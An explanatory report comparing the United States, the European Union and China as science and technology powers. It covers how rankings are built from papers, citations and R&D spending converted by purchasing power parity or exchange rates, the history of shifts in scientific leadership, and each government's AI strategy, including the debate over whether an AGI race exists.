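# The contest for technological leadership between the United States, the European Union and China, and the ranking of countries as science powers

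## What a science power is, and why states compare themselves

A science power is a country whose research output and capacity are large or good enough to influence science and technology worldwide. The United States has been the leading one since the Second World War. China has risen faster than any other large country since the 1990s, and the European Union belongs in the same class if its 27 member states are counted together. All three governments consider their standing in research important to their wealth and security, along with their standing in technologies that grow out of it, such as artificial intelligence and semiconductors. They cite rankings to show who is ahead, but there is no agreed measure of science power, and reputable rankings differ on who leads.

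Assessments in 2026 differ even on whether China has overtaken the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), China's share of the Nature Index, a count of papers in 178 leading journals, is now more than twice the American share. In 2015, when the index began, it was 37% of the American share. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, cites similar findings from a working paper by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, in which researchers in China wrote over 35% of the papers in top journals in 2022 and Americans wrote about 25%, down from 60% in 1980.

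Yet in December 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is state-run, and the data company Clarivate published a ranking with the United States in front. They used highly cited recent papers to compare countries across 128 narrow topics, or "research fronts", and found the United States first in more than half of them and China second. But China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025) described the two countries as level across 11 broad fields, with a slight American advantage overall.

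People disagree about which country leads in science because they choose to count different things, and a single official report can support both answers. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's statistics office for science and engineering, shows China far ahead by volume, with 1.08 million papers in 2024 against 440,000 for the United States. It also shows the United States ahead in the share of its papers that are highly cited. Of American papers from 2022, 1.7% were among the world's most cited 1% in their field and year, compared with 1.3% of Chinese papers.

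### Four ways to lead

Politicians spoke of science superpowers long before anyone defined the term. In 1964 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, warned his ministers of a world dominated by "scientific superpowers", according to Gilpin's *European disunion and the technology gap* (1968). Nearly sixty years later the British government promised to make the country a "science and tech superpower". The Lords Science and Technology Committee found in *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan* (2022) that the phrase had "no credible definition or underpinning".

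Technological leadership means being first, best or dominant in a technology, and the term is meaningful only when one specifies in which respect. Hegemony is stronger, and here means that one state can use technology to set the main rules for others. Japan spends more on research than any single country except China and the United States, so by any reasonable definition it is a science power but not a hegemon.

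A country can lead in research, invention, production or use. Research produces knowledge, recorded in papers. Invention turns knowledge into a device or process, recorded in patents. Production means making the thing at a price and quality that people will pay for, and use means its spread through firms, households and armies. A country often leads in some of these but not others. *The Technology Gap*, a Time essay of January 1967, gave the example of nuclear power: Britain had the world's first nuclear power stations but had recently sold only two abroad, while the American firms General Electric and Westinghouse had sold 15. The split is different today. Agarwal (2026) notes in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* that American firms attracted 60% of the world's venture capital in 2024 and Chinese firms 12%, while inventors in China received the most international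 patents in AI, semiconductors and several other fields.

Use is the hardest of the four to find in any ranking. Godin (2011), a historian of science statistics, surveyed official statistics in *Taking Statistics (More) Seriously* and found few measures of whether anyone uses the science and technology that countries produce. He attributed this to an old assumption in science policy that the benefits of research follow automatically once a government has paid for it. Rankings therefore give little credit to a country that adopts foreign inventions quickly and well.

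Even in research alone, a country can lead in more than one way. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, mapped tens of millions of articles published since 1990, placing concepts close together when the same papers and scientists connect them. A new area is forming where concepts converge quickly and attract growing attention, and the scientists nearest to these areas work disproportionately at Chinese institutions. The team also looked for "prescient" papers, which combine ideas in ways that seem highly improbable at publication but become routine some years later. The United States and Europe keep an advantage in these papers, above all in work that draws on distant disciplines. Lockhart and colleagues concede that some of this advantage may come from prestige, since an odd idea from a famous university is more likely to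 start a trend. But prestige cannot explain why India also does well.

### Inputs and outputs, totals and rates

A country's research inputs are chiefly money and people, and its outputs are papers, patents and trained graduates. Governments like to set targets for inputs because they can control them. The usual target is R&D intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of gross domestic product. European leaders agreed at Lisbon in 2000 to aim for 3% by 2010 (Zhou and Leydesdorff, 2006, *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science*). In 2024 the EU spent 2.1%. The Lords Science and Technology Committee welcomed Britain's target of 2.4% by 2027 and asked for measurable outcomes too.

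It is useful to measure both spending and outputs, because a country can spend a great deal and discover little. Output counts are also flawed. Scientists publish more when their employers reward them for it, and NCSES warns that paper mills, businesses that fabricate articles and sell the authorship, make raw counts harder to interpret.

The other distinction is between totals and rates. Adjusted for purchasing power, China spent slightly more on R&D than the United States in 2024. Its R&D intensity, or spending as a share of GDP, was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% in the United States, 5.1% in South Korea and, according to Agarwal, 6.8% in Israel. The distinction also matters for highly cited papers. Leydesdorff and Wagner (2009), in *Is the United States losing ground in science?*, reported that the United States ranked second to Switzerland in the 1990s on the most cited 1% of papers. This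 ranking must refer to rates, because Switzerland produces only a small fraction as many papers as the United States.

By a rough calculation, China produces more papers in the world's top 1% than the United States, though a smaller share of its papers rank that high. For 2022 NCSES counts about 892,000 Chinese papers and 449,000 American ones. Taking 1.3% of the Chinese papers and 1.7% of the American ones gives around 11,600 and 7,600 top papers. These figures are rough because NCSES splits each paper among its authors' countries when it calculates totals, but gives every country full credit when it calculates percentages. This mismatch understates the American total, because American scientists write far more of their papers with foreign coauthors, but probably not by enough to reverse the order.

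Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024), in *China’s Rising Leadership in Global Science*, found the same divergence among people. They used a machine-learning model to identify the leaders of nearly six million international research teams. In American–Chinese teams, scientists in China made up about 30% of the leaders in 2010 and 45% in 2023. At that rate, they would reach parity in 2027 or 2028. But China also supplies many of the supporting scientists. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each country's share of supporters from its share of leaders, the projected date of parity moved to after 2087. A projection sixty years beyond the data is poor evidence about the 2080s, but the adjustment does show that most of China's gain so far has come from supplying more scientists.

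The total amount of top work seems the better guide to power between states, because a rival's best thousand laboratories are no weaker if it also has ten thousand mediocre ones. A rate is more useful for judging how well a country turns people and money into knowledge.

### How the lead moved, and who was counting

Rankings of science are older than the government statistics they now use. Godin (2010), in *The culture of numbers*, traces them to the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, who in the first years of the 20th century compiled a directory of about 4,000 scientists, asked leading figures in each discipline to rank them, and listed universities by how many of the best thousand they employed. Cattell also compared American states by their number of scientists, in total and per million inhabitants. His motive was partly eugenic, as he feared for the nation's stock of talent.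 From the 1940s governments took over the counting and shifted its focus to spending, both to restrain research budgets and to argue for larger ones. Godin found that military needs drove much of this early official work. The link between science and national strength is still the main reason states compare themselves. Scientific leadership has underpinned American economic and military primacy since the Second World War, according to a policy note from the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank.

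Scientific leadership has moved between countries before. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, the historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth and two co-authors placed the centre of world science in France in 1740, then in Germany, Britain and finally America. They argued that each declining power overrated itself and wrote, in a line quoted by *Physics Today*, that "the elite could not imagine that the centre would shift."

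It is as hard to date when the United States took the lead in science as it is for China. Wu and colleagues say it overtook Germany early in the 20th century, but according to an article from Ohio State University, it passed the United Kingdom in number of papers only in 1948. Between those dates, the Nazi government drove out many of Germany's best scientists, and the war wrecked laboratories across Europe and Japan. *The Shifting Landscape of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes America's post-war position as partly a historical anomaly, because its science system was expanding while most other industrial countries had to rebuild theirs. Its lead was bound to shrink somewhat once those countries had rebuilt.

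The United States had its first major scare about falling behind in technology in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans had taken their technical superiority for granted, and the launch implied that Soviet rockets could reach their cities. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and funded education in science, mathematics and languages on the grounds of national defence.

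In the 1960s western Europe came to fear an ally, the United States. Time described an "almost obsessive fear" of economic conquest by American technology. De Gaulle's warning dates from this period, as does *The American Challenge*, the 1967 book by the French editor Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber. The Spectator's *Catching up* called the challenge "primarily one of technological superiority". The economist Richard Nelson was less alarmed. Nelson (1967), in *The Technology Gap*, pointed out that the gap had existed since the 19th century and that people were treating several separate things as one. He maintained that its military and economic consequences could be separated, and that the civilian benefit from America's huge military research was negligible. Nelson's reading has held up well, but the alarm had a greater lasting effect. Godin (2003), in *The emergence of S&T indicators*, shows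 that the dispute gave the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the club of industrial democracies, the opportunity to develop the first worldwide indicators of science and technology. The OECD's study of the gap included a method for ranking countries on many statistics at once.

Americans began to worry about Japan in the 1980s, and OECD figures in a United Nations University publication show why. Japanese R&D spending had grown by nearly 10% a year in real terms since the late 1960s. By 1982 Japan accounted for 18.5% of the combined total for itself, the United States and western Europe, while the United States accounted for 48.9%. Excluding defence research, which was the comparison that mattered to people who feared for car and chip makers, the shares were 22.4% and 43.0%. The worry also changed the statistics. Godin writes that the category of "high technology"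 came into use, along with figures on how countries kept or lost their place in world trade. Japan's challenge later faded, and its share of the world's R&D spending fell from 14% in 2000 to 7% in 2024.

China started from almost nothing. After it began to open its economy in 1978, the government sent students and scholars abroad, favoured applied research in the 1980s and built up research universities in the 1990s. In January 2006 it adopted a long-term plan to make China a first-rank science power by 2050. China had already risen from 15th in the world in number of papers in 1995 to fifth in 2004, and it ranked second in 2006, according to Mattmiller's *UW-Madison historian predicts the end of science 'superpowers'* (2008). A Chinese report covered in China Daily's *China now a key contributor to global scientific knowledge* (2026) puts the country's share of the world's basic-research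 papers at 0.9% in 1985 and 32.6% in 2024.

It is harder to say how much of this the state caused. *The rise of China in academic research*, a European Central Bank working paper by Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, compares the fields that the 2006 plan favoured (physics, chemistry, biology and medicine) with mathematics and economics, which it largely passed over. In 40 top journals, output in the favoured fields rose by roughly 26% relative to the other two. Mathematics and economics are a weak basis for comparison, because extra money of any kind does less for subjects that need few laboratories. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the once common view that research directed from the top must fail.

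China's rise has reduced the American share of the world's scientific papers, but not the number the United States publishes. The United States published about 428,000 papers in 2014 and 440,000 in 2024, while its share of the world total fell from nearly 20% to about 12%. When the fall was much smaller, Leydesdorff and Wagner had already pointed out that shares must sum to 100%, so a newcomer's gain looks like everyone else's loss. Agarwal dates China's move to first place in total papers to 2017, Cozariuc and colleagues to 2022, and Ohio State University to 2024.

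### One union or 27 countries

The European Union's place in a ranking of science powers depends on whether one counts it as a single unit or as 27 states. As a single unit, it ranks third in the world, with $612 billion of R&D spending in 2024. Germany, its highest-ranked member state, spent $193 billion, which puts it behind Japan. Each member state has its own ministries, universities and budget. Their common research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of €95.5 billion over seven years, only a few per cent of all R&D spending in the union.

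With papers the choice once decided who came first. Zhou and Leydesdorff calculated shares of the world total for the 15 countries that made up the EU until 2004 and for the 25 that made it up afterwards:

| Share of world papers (%) | 1993 | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.7 | 33.7 | 30.5 |
| EU-15 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| EU-25 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
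| Germany | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| China | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

The EU-15 passed the United States in scientific output in 1994 and was 15% ahead ten years later, though no member state produced even a third as much as the United States. However, Leydesdorff and Wagner found that the United States led the EU in quality by a factor of almost two, measured by the most cited 1% of papers.

Adding up the member states' papers does not give the right total for the EU either. France and Germany each get credit for a paper by laboratories in Lyon and Munich, but the EU should count it only once, so Zhou and Leydesdorff had to subtract these overlaps. Such a paper also counts as an international collaboration, while one by laboratories in Boston and San Francisco does not, although those cities are several times as far apart. This is partly why 57% of German papers in 2024 had a foreign co-author, compared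 with 41% of American ones.

The EU's membership also changes. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, the EU lost the country that had been its largest producer of papers in 2004, although no laboratory had closed. Treating the EU as a single power makes most sense in the areas where it acts together, such as its market rules and its common programme. Member states still make most decisions about research money, and DW's *China is the new science power* (2025) attributed many of Europe's failed attempts at a turnaround to national sensitivities and restrictions.

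## How Washington, Beijing and Brussels describe the contest

The American, Chinese and European governments all treat technology as a contest, but their strategies differ on what there is to win, against whom, by when and by what means. In outline:

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Dominance in AI and the power to set standards | Self-reliance and world-leading science and industry | Freedom from dependence, and faster growth |
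| Rival | "Competitors", chiefly China | Seldom named; chiefly the United States | The United States and China, which are also its suppliers |
| Finish line | None; a lead to keep | 2030 for AI, 2035 for science and technology | None; targets for investment and computing |
| Remedy | Fewer rules, more data centres, exports | State-directed research, AI throughout the economy | Joint investment, shared computing centres, wider use of AI |

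### The United States: a lead to keep

The United States once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that this was no longer enough and that in technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the earlier goal, this one has no point at which a government has achieved it, and slowing a rival serves it as much as speeding up does. Three weeks after the speech, the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

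*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction is less than two pages long and uses the word "race" six times and "dominance" three times. The administration expects the winner to gain wealth, new medicines and military strength, as well as hegemony, because "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

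The White House gave no argument for that last claim, which is open to doubt. European privacy law has changed how companies behave far outside Europe, although few of the largest technology companies are European. The plan also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which would hardly be necessary if size alone determined standards.

The introduction refers only to "competitors" and never names China. China appears later, for instance in a proposal to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, still described the policy as seeking American supremacy "in the race with China".

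The White House compared the AI race to the space race, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the 1969 Moon landing, which most Americans regard as the moment the space race was won. In the statement that opens the plan, Trump called on the country to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, so the United States would have to keep its lead after gaining it. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, spoke in 2025 of judging success by market share, meaning how much of the world runs on American chips and models. Market share can be measured, but a country can later lose what it has gained.

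American officials are also inconsistent about whether the United States is ahead. The plan's first sentence is about achieving dominance and its fourth is about retaining it. Sacks argued that the country must win "to remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Nearly a year later, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented a new cybersecurity order as a way to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader". A government that describes its country as a leader in danger of being overtaken can claim credit for the lead and still demand urgency.

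The administration believes private companies will win the race if the government lets them, so the plan calls for repealing rules that hinder AI, limiting some federal money for states with burdensome AI laws, speeding up permits for data centres and power supply, and persuading allies to build on American technology. It also encourages developers to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, because these could become the standard in business and research worldwide.

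The White House wrote that the main bottleneck was often the "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large organisations, and no longer a lack of models or tools. It listed complex regulation, distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. This passage fits awkwardly with the rest of the plan, because if unclear standards keep hospitals from buying AI, some rules would speed up adoption. The White House accordingly called for national standards in fields such as health care and farming, and for regular assessments of how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. So even the government most inclined of the three to see the contest as a race treats diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, as part of it.

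In November 2025 Trump extended the race from AI to science as a whole. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort required to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It directs the Department of Energy to combine government datasets and the supercomputers of its national laboratories into one platform, on which scientists can train AI models and automate experiments. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This comes closer to defining what winning would mean than anything in the Action Plan, but there is no agreed way to measure the productivity of research, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single product and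 a clear test of success.

The following month, Trump linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" in an order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation was a poll of his social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior".

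Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The executive order gives the term a far wider meaning, which includes spam filters. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The order also told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a new definition within 60 days. Until Congress adopts one, an American official who speaks of leading the world in super intelligence may mean superhuman machines or ordinary software, such as better programs for tax offices.

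Trump's remarks suggest that relative position matters most to him. He said in a November 2026 television interview, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), that he did not "mind guardrails" unless they put the country "in a deep second position". Kratsios had told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Yet in December Trump conceded that the technology "might be too super" and called for some care.

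### China: self-reliance with dates attached

Chinese plans, unlike American ones, set a timetable. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition and said that China still lagged behind developed countries. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead in some technologies by 2025, and reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and application by 2030, as the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation. The core AI industry was to grow to 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030.

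The 2030 goal is most often cited as evidence that China is racing for supremacy. The plan's text partly supports this, since the State Council said it wanted a first-mover advantage. But a country can be a leading centre without excluding others, and the plan's targets concern industry and research and don't require any other country to fall behind.

President Xi Jinping has stressed China's dependence on foreign technology more than its rank. Chinese officials use the term "core technologies" for those whose loss or denial would stall the economy or the armed forces. In May 2018 Xi told the country's leading scientists that China could not obtain such technologies by asking, buying or begging. A month earlier the American government had barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which forced ZTE to halt its main operations. Officials and newspapers came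 to speak of "stranglehold" technologies (literally, ones that grip the neck) and to treat a list of them as a list of tasks. Chinese texts seldom name the rival that controls these technologies, but most readers would understand it to be the United States.

Xi has since used harder language, describing high technology in June 2024 as the front line and "main battlefield" of international competition. At its 2022 congress, the Communist Party had already moved the 2006 plan's deadline for becoming a first-rank science power from 2050 to 2035.

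Chinese officials still describe their country as rising. On the day Trump signed his renaming order, the science minister, Yin Hejun, told reporters in Beijing that China was moving from "participant and contributor" in world science to "pioneer and leader". According to China Daily's *Nation targets innovation leadership* (2026), Yin said that R&D spending had reached 2.8% of GDP in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time. He claimed first place for China in international patent applications and in papers in high-level journals, but only ninth in overall innovation capacity. His list of core technologies to master began with integrated circuits, industrial machine tools and high-end instruments, which suits a government worried about what it cannot yet make. AI came afterwards, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, as a field in which to strengthen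 research.

China's policy on AI itself mainly promotes its use. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for a policy called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set penetration targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, though these rates depend heavily on which devices count as smart. By 2035 China is to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies and urge the country to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial applications of AI.

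Chinese leaders also reject the idea of a race for dominance, at least in documents meant for foreigners. China's constitution commits the country to opposing hegemonism. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

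This deserves scepticism, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has an obvious interest in denouncing monopolies, and Xi's own phrase "main battlefield" is hard to reconcile with it. The offer still matters because it appeals to the many governments that expect to buy AI from others, and because an organisation based in China would give Beijing some of the influence over standards that Washington hopes to gain from market share.

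### The European Union: dependence as the opponent

European leaders prefer to speak of technological sovereignty, the aim of not depending on others for key technologies, and rarely speak of dominance. This aim fits poorly with the idea of a race, since every competitor could achieve it at once. In 2020 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defined technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to make its own choices according to its own values and rules. Since 2024 one of the Commission's vice-presidents has had the phrase in her job title.

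The fullest statement of the European problem is *The future of European competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Draghi argued that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's mainly because Europe had missed the first digital revolution. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU ones 6%.

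Draghi proposed additional investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year, more joint borrowing, fewer overlapping rules and a more complete single market. His aim was growth, because he thought Europe could not otherwise pay for its welfare states, climate policy and defence. He judged it too late for Europe to build general rivals to the big American cloud companies, and saw better prospects in applying AI to industries where Europe was already strong, such as cars, robotics and pharmaceuticals.

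The Commission has since adopted more of the American vocabulary. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen rejected the view that Europe was late to the AI race and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs". Vice President Vance warned there that onerous regulation would paralyse AI. Two months later the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make Europe a leader in AI. The Commission promised up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised better access to data and help for companies that want to use AI, since only 13.5% of EU companies used it in 2024.

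In November 2026 EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. By then the plan had grown to seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Von der Leyen put the total cost of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, so the gigafactories would be at most 6% of her estimate.

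These plans combine two aims that can conflict. To lead in AI as soon as possible, a government should buy the best chips available, which are American, but to become independent it should build its own and accept being slower for years. The gigafactories give Europe control over the buildings and who may use them, but not over the supply of chips.

Many analysts doubt that Europe is in contention at all. In *The world's powers are engaged in a fierce technological race*, a summary published by the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Pannier credits Europe with remarkable strengths in niches such as machines for the semiconductor industry and 5G equipment, but finds the overall comparison with the "two giants" painful. Pannier traces Europe's focus on sovereignty to two events. The United States acted against the Chinese company Huawei's 5G equipment on security grounds, and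 then the pandemic showed how easily supply chains could break. Europeans learned from both that a supplier could be a danger, a different lesson from the one Americans drew from Sputnik.

### Are they in the same race?

All three governments plainly want to make or control advanced chips, and they want their companies to sell AI abroad and their industries to use it. In those markets, a sale by one side often comes at another's expense. The dispute is about whether China is also racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, or something more capable. If the first country to build such a system gained a decisive advantage, the race would have a clear winner, and coming second could be disastrous.

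The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this view in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a rival Chinese programme. The US executive branch did not adopt the goal in those terms. The introduction to the Action Plan mentions neither AGI nor superhuman AI, and describes the rewards as drugs, materials, energy and new forms of education.

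In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the United States and China are not racing towards the same goal. He found little sign that China's leaders were trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate, and warned that American talk of such a race could bring it about. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China was concentrating on using existing AI. Official Chinese texts offer good evidence for their account of China. When Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance and a focus on applications, and the targets of AI Plus all concern the use of AI.

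However, in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI, and the city of Beijing soon published measures to promote it. In a January 2025 report, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and a colleague at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a large programme in Wuhan. They argued that China was pursuing general intelligence by another route, through AI that learns from robots, factories and the life of a whole city, and that Americans who watched only large language models would miss it. Chinese companies discuss AGI more openly than their government does. The founder of DeepSeek has called AGI the company's goal, and in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba set out a path to superintelligence.

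Trump said in November 2026 that Xi was "all in to SI", according to Inside the Suits. The remark adds nothing to the evidence, because by then Trump's government used SI to mean any AI.

The two camps disagree partly about what counts as racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks what China's leaders intend. His argument is stronger on the public record up to 2025, because a government that believed the first AGI would decide everything would probably not choose the market penetration of smart devices as its headline target. Hannas and Chang ask where Chinese research could lead. A country can reach general AI even if its leaders haven't based their strategy on it, particularly if several of its largest companies are trying. China's emphasis on applications may also reflect its shortage of advanced chips, in which case the emphasis could change when the shortage eases. The Manhattan Project is a caution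 for both sides. Its scientists had good reason, given what they knew, to fear they were racing Germany, but the race was largely imaginary because German leaders had given up on building a bomb in time for the war.

The official texts also resemble each other. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany through close reading. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, then used it to promise quite different futures. An interpretive study of four documents cannot show how common race language is, or whether it has grown. It does suggest how governments with different aims can come to sound like contestants, because a government that treats a technology as inevitable can only choose whether to be early or late.

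Calling the contest a race also implies that one country's gain is another's loss, which can be tested in science. Wagner and Cai (2026), in *Network Evolution and National Interests*, used 136.6 million publications from 2001 to 2024 to map which countries' researchers write papers together. They measured each country's "betweenness", or how often it lies on the shortest chain of co-authorship linking two others. If researchers in Kenya and Vietnam both publish with Americans but never with each other, the shortest chain between Kenya and Vietnam runs through the United States. Once Kenyans and Vietnamese write papers together, the shortest chain links their countries directly.

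On this measure the United States fell from about 0.17 in 2003 to 0.035 in 2024, a drop of roughly 80%, and no other country took its place. Britain also fell, from about 0.085 to 0.02, and China stayed close to zero. The middleman's role shrank because so many countries now deal with each other directly. In 1980 only 17 countries published more than 5,000 articles a year, and by 2020 more than 70 did.

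The result changes when Wagner and Cai count how many papers each pair of countries writes together. The United States still dominates, with a score of about 0.91 in 2024, while China rises from near zero to about 0.10, roughly level with Britain. They conclude that the United States has lost its position as a broker but kept its deep partnerships, and that policymakers may be mistaking the loss of that position for a general scientific decline.

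China played a part in the change. Its earlier share of international papers helps to predict later shifts in the network, which Wagner and Cai attribute to researchers elsewhere seeking out increasingly good Chinese partners. This does not prove that China caused the shifts, since many other things grew in the same years. The simple version of the measure is also easily distorted, because a single physics paper with authors in 40 countries creates 780 links between pairs of countries. But the decline appears across the six major fields Wagner and Cai examined, so physics alone is unlikely to explain it.

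Their evidence strongly suggests that open science is not zero-sum. It has less bearing on the contest the White House describes, because companies build the most capable AI models and publish only part of what they learn. Unlike a published result, which every country can use at once, a shipment of advanced chips can go to only one buyer.

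## How research money, researchers and papers are counted

According to the OECD, China spent either slightly more on research and development than the United States in 2024 or about half as much, depending only on the rate used to convert yuan to dollars. Counts of scientists and papers depend on similar choices, such as which country gets credit for a foreign student's doctorate or for a paper with authors in several countries.

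### Turning yuan and euros into dollars

Research spending converted at the market exchange rate, the rate at which banks trade currencies, is a poor guide to how much research a country does, because wages and rents are lower in China and the same sum hires more people there. Economists usually prefer purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts currencies according to what each buys in its own country. If the same basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 350 yuan in China, the PPP rate is 3.5 yuan to the dollar.

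The OECD (2026) compared spending in 2024 at three different rates. Chinese organisations spent about 3.63 trillion yuan on R&D that year and American ones about $1.009 trillion, so the sums are easy to repeat. The percentages below are the OECD's and the dollar amounts are approximate:

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | China's spending | China as % of US | EU as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP rate for 2024 | 3.5 | $1.03 trillion | 102 | 60 |
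| PPP rate for 2020 | 4 | $0.91 trillion | 90–95 | not given |
| Market exchange rate | about 7.2 | $0.50 trillion | about 50 | 43 |

The OECD puts the market rate at 6 yuan to the dollar, but at that rate China's total would be 60% of the American total. For it to be 50%, the rate would have to be about 7.2, which is close to the actual average for 2024.

The PPP rate fell from 4 yuan to 3.5 in four years mainly because prices rose faster in the United States than in China. Applying the older rate to 2024 money ignores that inflation. But the newer rate is an estimate, and the OECD warns that future price surveys may change PPP rates significantly. A Chinese lead of 2% is well within that uncertainty. The American total is uncertain too. *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), a National Science Board report to the president and Congress, puts it at $993 billion by the national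 definition and $1.009 trillion after an adjustment for international comparability. That $16 billion adjustment is nearly as large as China's lead of $19 billion.

Several organisations announced in 2026 that China had moved ahead, but their announcements do not corroborate one another because they all used the OECD's conversion. The announcements came from the National Science Board, the Association of American Universities (in Hourihan's *It's Official*) and Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). NISTEP's totals were 97.1 trillion yen for China and 95.3 trillion for the United States, as reported in FACTA's *科学技術主要3指標で／中国が「初の三冠王」達成* (2026).

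In October 2026 Luo Qiushi of China's National Bureau of Statistics still called China the world's second-largest investor in R&D, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Luo was right at market exchange rates, which Xinhua used to convert the 2025 total of 3.93 trillion yuan into $584.5 billion, an implied rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Applying the same rate to 2024 raises China's spending from 50% of the American total to 54%, even though the amount of research is unchanged. This is one reason economists distrust market rates for comparing R&D spending.

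PPP has a different weakness, which the OECD points out: the available rates are designed for gross domestic product, not for R&D. They are based on a basket that includes food, housing and haircuts, while laboratories also need microscopes and gene sequencers, which they often import at world prices. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 60 million yuan on staff and 40 million on imported equipment. At a PPP rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, the whole budget is worth $28.6 million. If the equipment is converted at a market rate of 7.2 instead, the budget is worth $22.7 million, about a fifth less. PPP could also err in the other direction. If the gap between Chinese and American research salaries is wider than the gap in general prices, PPP understates how many researchers the money hires. Without price data for research itself, nobody can say which error is larger.

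PPP is more suitable for estimating how much research goes on inside a country, since much of the money pays people who live there, while market rates are better for estimating what a country could buy abroad, including advanced chips and the services of foreign scientists. China and the United States do about the same amount of research, as far as anyone can measure, but the United States could buy far more abroad.

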